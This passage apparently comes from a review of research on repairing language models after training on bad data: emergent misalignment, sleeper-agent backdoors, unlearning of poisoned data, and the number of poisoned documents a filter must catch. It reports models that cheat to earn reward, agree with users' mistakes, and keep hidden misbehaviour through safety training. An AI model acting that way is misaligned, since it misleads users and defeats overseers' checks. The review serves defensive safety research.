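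The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). Mistakes by the judge could produce a rate that low, though the untouched model's rate of zero makes this less likely. Later clean training also worked far better than mixing the same kind of conversations into the training set. Even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, 22.3% of answers under the template were misaligned. Training on a mixture keeps rewarding insecure answers to coding requests, which encourages the model to learn when to give them, whereas later clean training includes no insecure code to reinforce the behavior.

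The pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that they trained on up to about 43,000 clean conversations. It also recurred with a different set of clean data. Other reminders of code had the same effect, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. A developer who doesn't know what the bad data looked like would have trouble guessing which prompts to try.

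Much more misalignment can remain after a longer course of bad training. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks. The safety training resembled only the chat-like tests, so it appears to have suppressed the misalignment on a scale that matters in practice.

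Dubiński and colleagues also cite the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a trigger. The misbehaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks, much as the gibberish planted during pretraining survived chatbot training.

### Misaligning a repaired model again

A repair might also fail by leaving a model easy to corrupt again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. Their dataset had 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. At first, the repair looked fast and permanent, because misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

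The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and training on the risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They don't explain how longer answers had protected the model, but any repair experiment could be misleading if its good and bad answers also differ in length, format or tone.

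Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of the repair inside the model by tracking how the direction of the weight changes shifted during training. The direction swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so this measure can't show whether a behaviour has gone for good. The safe answers produced smaller gradients than the risky ones, perhaps because they were closer to what the model already tended to write.

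These results leave open whether a repaired model relearns bad behaviour *faster* than one that never had it. Testing this would require giving both models the same bad data and counting the examples each needs to reach the same rate of misaligned answers. Rao and colleagues come close to this test with their three phases, but they conclude only that the model can be misaligned again.

### Clean training that backfires

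Whether retraining repairs a model can depend on which method made it unsafe. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods by using them first to make models unsafe and then to make them safe again. Overall, retraining partly repaired the models, though it often made them slightly less useful. But it sometimes made models *less* safe if they had been made unsafe with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or IA3, which rescales some of the model's internal signals. The paper does not explain why.

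Training on answers that are appropriate in one setting can also make a model misbehave in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that all suited the situations in the training set, then tested them in situations where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. These models were not being repaired, but clean data used for repair could have the same effect, and checking each example separately would not reveal the problem.

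#### Training a model on its own answers

Good answers are expensive to collect, so a developer might train a model on its own answers instead. Consistency training aims to make a model's answers consistent, for instance by having it write several answers to a question and training it on the one it is most confident in. This requires no correct labels, but if the model consistently mistakes deer for horses, the training could reinforce the mistake.

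*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven consistency training methods on open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned beforehand to misbehave in one of four ways. The table gives the share of runs in which the misbehaviour became rarer, and the average change in percentage points under one of the strongest methods, which trains the model to have the same internal activity whether or not the prompt contains a cue for the misbehaviour.

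| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it became rarer | Change under the activity method |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 |
| Cheating to earn a reward | 63% | −55.2 |
| Relying on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 25% | +18.8 |

Consistency training often repairs a model, but when models had already learned to agree with users who were wrong, it usually made them more willing to do so. They had learned the habit from correct data. In their training set, users always worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers correctly and the model confirmed the answer, so it learned to confirm answers without checking them.

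The paper's explanation is that agreeable answers all followed much the same template of validation and praise, while the attempts to cheat varied widely. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much in the cheating data as in the agreeable data. This resembles the difference between consistent and random errors, because the agreeable answers all reinforce one habit and the varied attempts to cheat do not.

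A comparison with simpler training supports part of this. When models trained on one of their own answers per prompt, with no selection, cheating fell by 7.1 points and agreement with mistakes hardly changed (−0.7). Agreement with mistakes rose by 4.2 points when the most confident of three answers was picked, and by 7.8 when the model revised its own draft. Selection and revision therefore seem to entrench this agreement. The improvement in emergent misalignment was frequent but small, at only 0.8 points under the simpler training.

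Another experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to cheat, and replaced 25% or 50% of the self-generated labels with another model's answers. Answers from an ordinary chat model of the same size improved the repair, but answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter chat model made it worse. The paper concludes that the source of the labels matters more than their quality, although one model and one kind of misbehaviour are limited evidence for that. The result is still a reason not to assume that a stronger model will write better repair data.

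The entrenchment may be less of a problem for finished chatbots. Consistency training raised agreement with mistakes by 19.8 points in base Llama models, which have had only pretraining, but barely changed it in the chat versions (−0.2). However, compliance with harmful requests, measured in a separate test, increased in 489 of 494 runs. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, including in models whose original misbehaviour had improved.

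### Removing the influence of bad examples

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget particular examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without them. Unlearning can easily fall short of that ideal. For example, training could raise the error on a deer labelled "horse" until the network no longer answers "horse", without teaching it to answer "deer".

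In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. Later tests are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels (5% or 10% of the training pictures), and gave each method the full list of bad examples. One method, PGU, could no longer preserve accuracy on test pictures when it had to forget 5,000 examples. Success also varied a good deal between flipped labels and planted triggers.

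In practice, a developer will probably find only some of the poisoned examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out that retraining from scratch is then no longer the gold standard, because the undetected examples plant the trigger again. Their method instead edits the trained model, using the identified examples as a guide to what the rest have taught it. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

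### What each repair needs to know

| Repair | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | the original data and a nearly complete list of bad examples | missed examples do the same damage again |
| Unlearning | a list of bad examples, which for some methods can be partial | the influence remains, or accuracy falls |
| Further clean training | trustworthy new answers, but no list | bad behaviour survives in situations like the bad data |
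| Consistency training | neither a list nor correct answers | it strengthens habits that are already uniform |

Further clean training is the only one of these methods that needs good answers but no knowledge of the old data. But the developer does need that knowledge to check the result, because the prompts most likely to reveal remaining problems are those that resemble the bad examples.

For retraining, the experiments on how much contamination does harm give an idea of how many bad examples a developer has to find. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish behaviour and 100 did not. To get from N such documents down to 100, a developer has to find a share of

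1 − 100 / N.

To leave only 100 poisoned documents, a filter must remove 60% of 250, 80% of 500 or 99% of 10,000. Because the number needed for an attack is nearly constant, a filter that catches 90% of the poison would stop an attacker who planted 1,000 documents, since 100 would remain, but not one who planted 2,500, since 250 would remain.

Emergent misalignment may depend on the share of wrong answers rather than their number. If so, a developer whose fine-tuning set holds 3,000 correct health answers and 3,000 subtly wrong ones would have to find and delete more than two thirds of the wrong ones, leaving fewer than 1,000, to get below the 25% at which Wang and colleagues saw misalignment. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% wrong answers. Getting down to that share would mean finding and deleting about 95% of them, leaving about 158.
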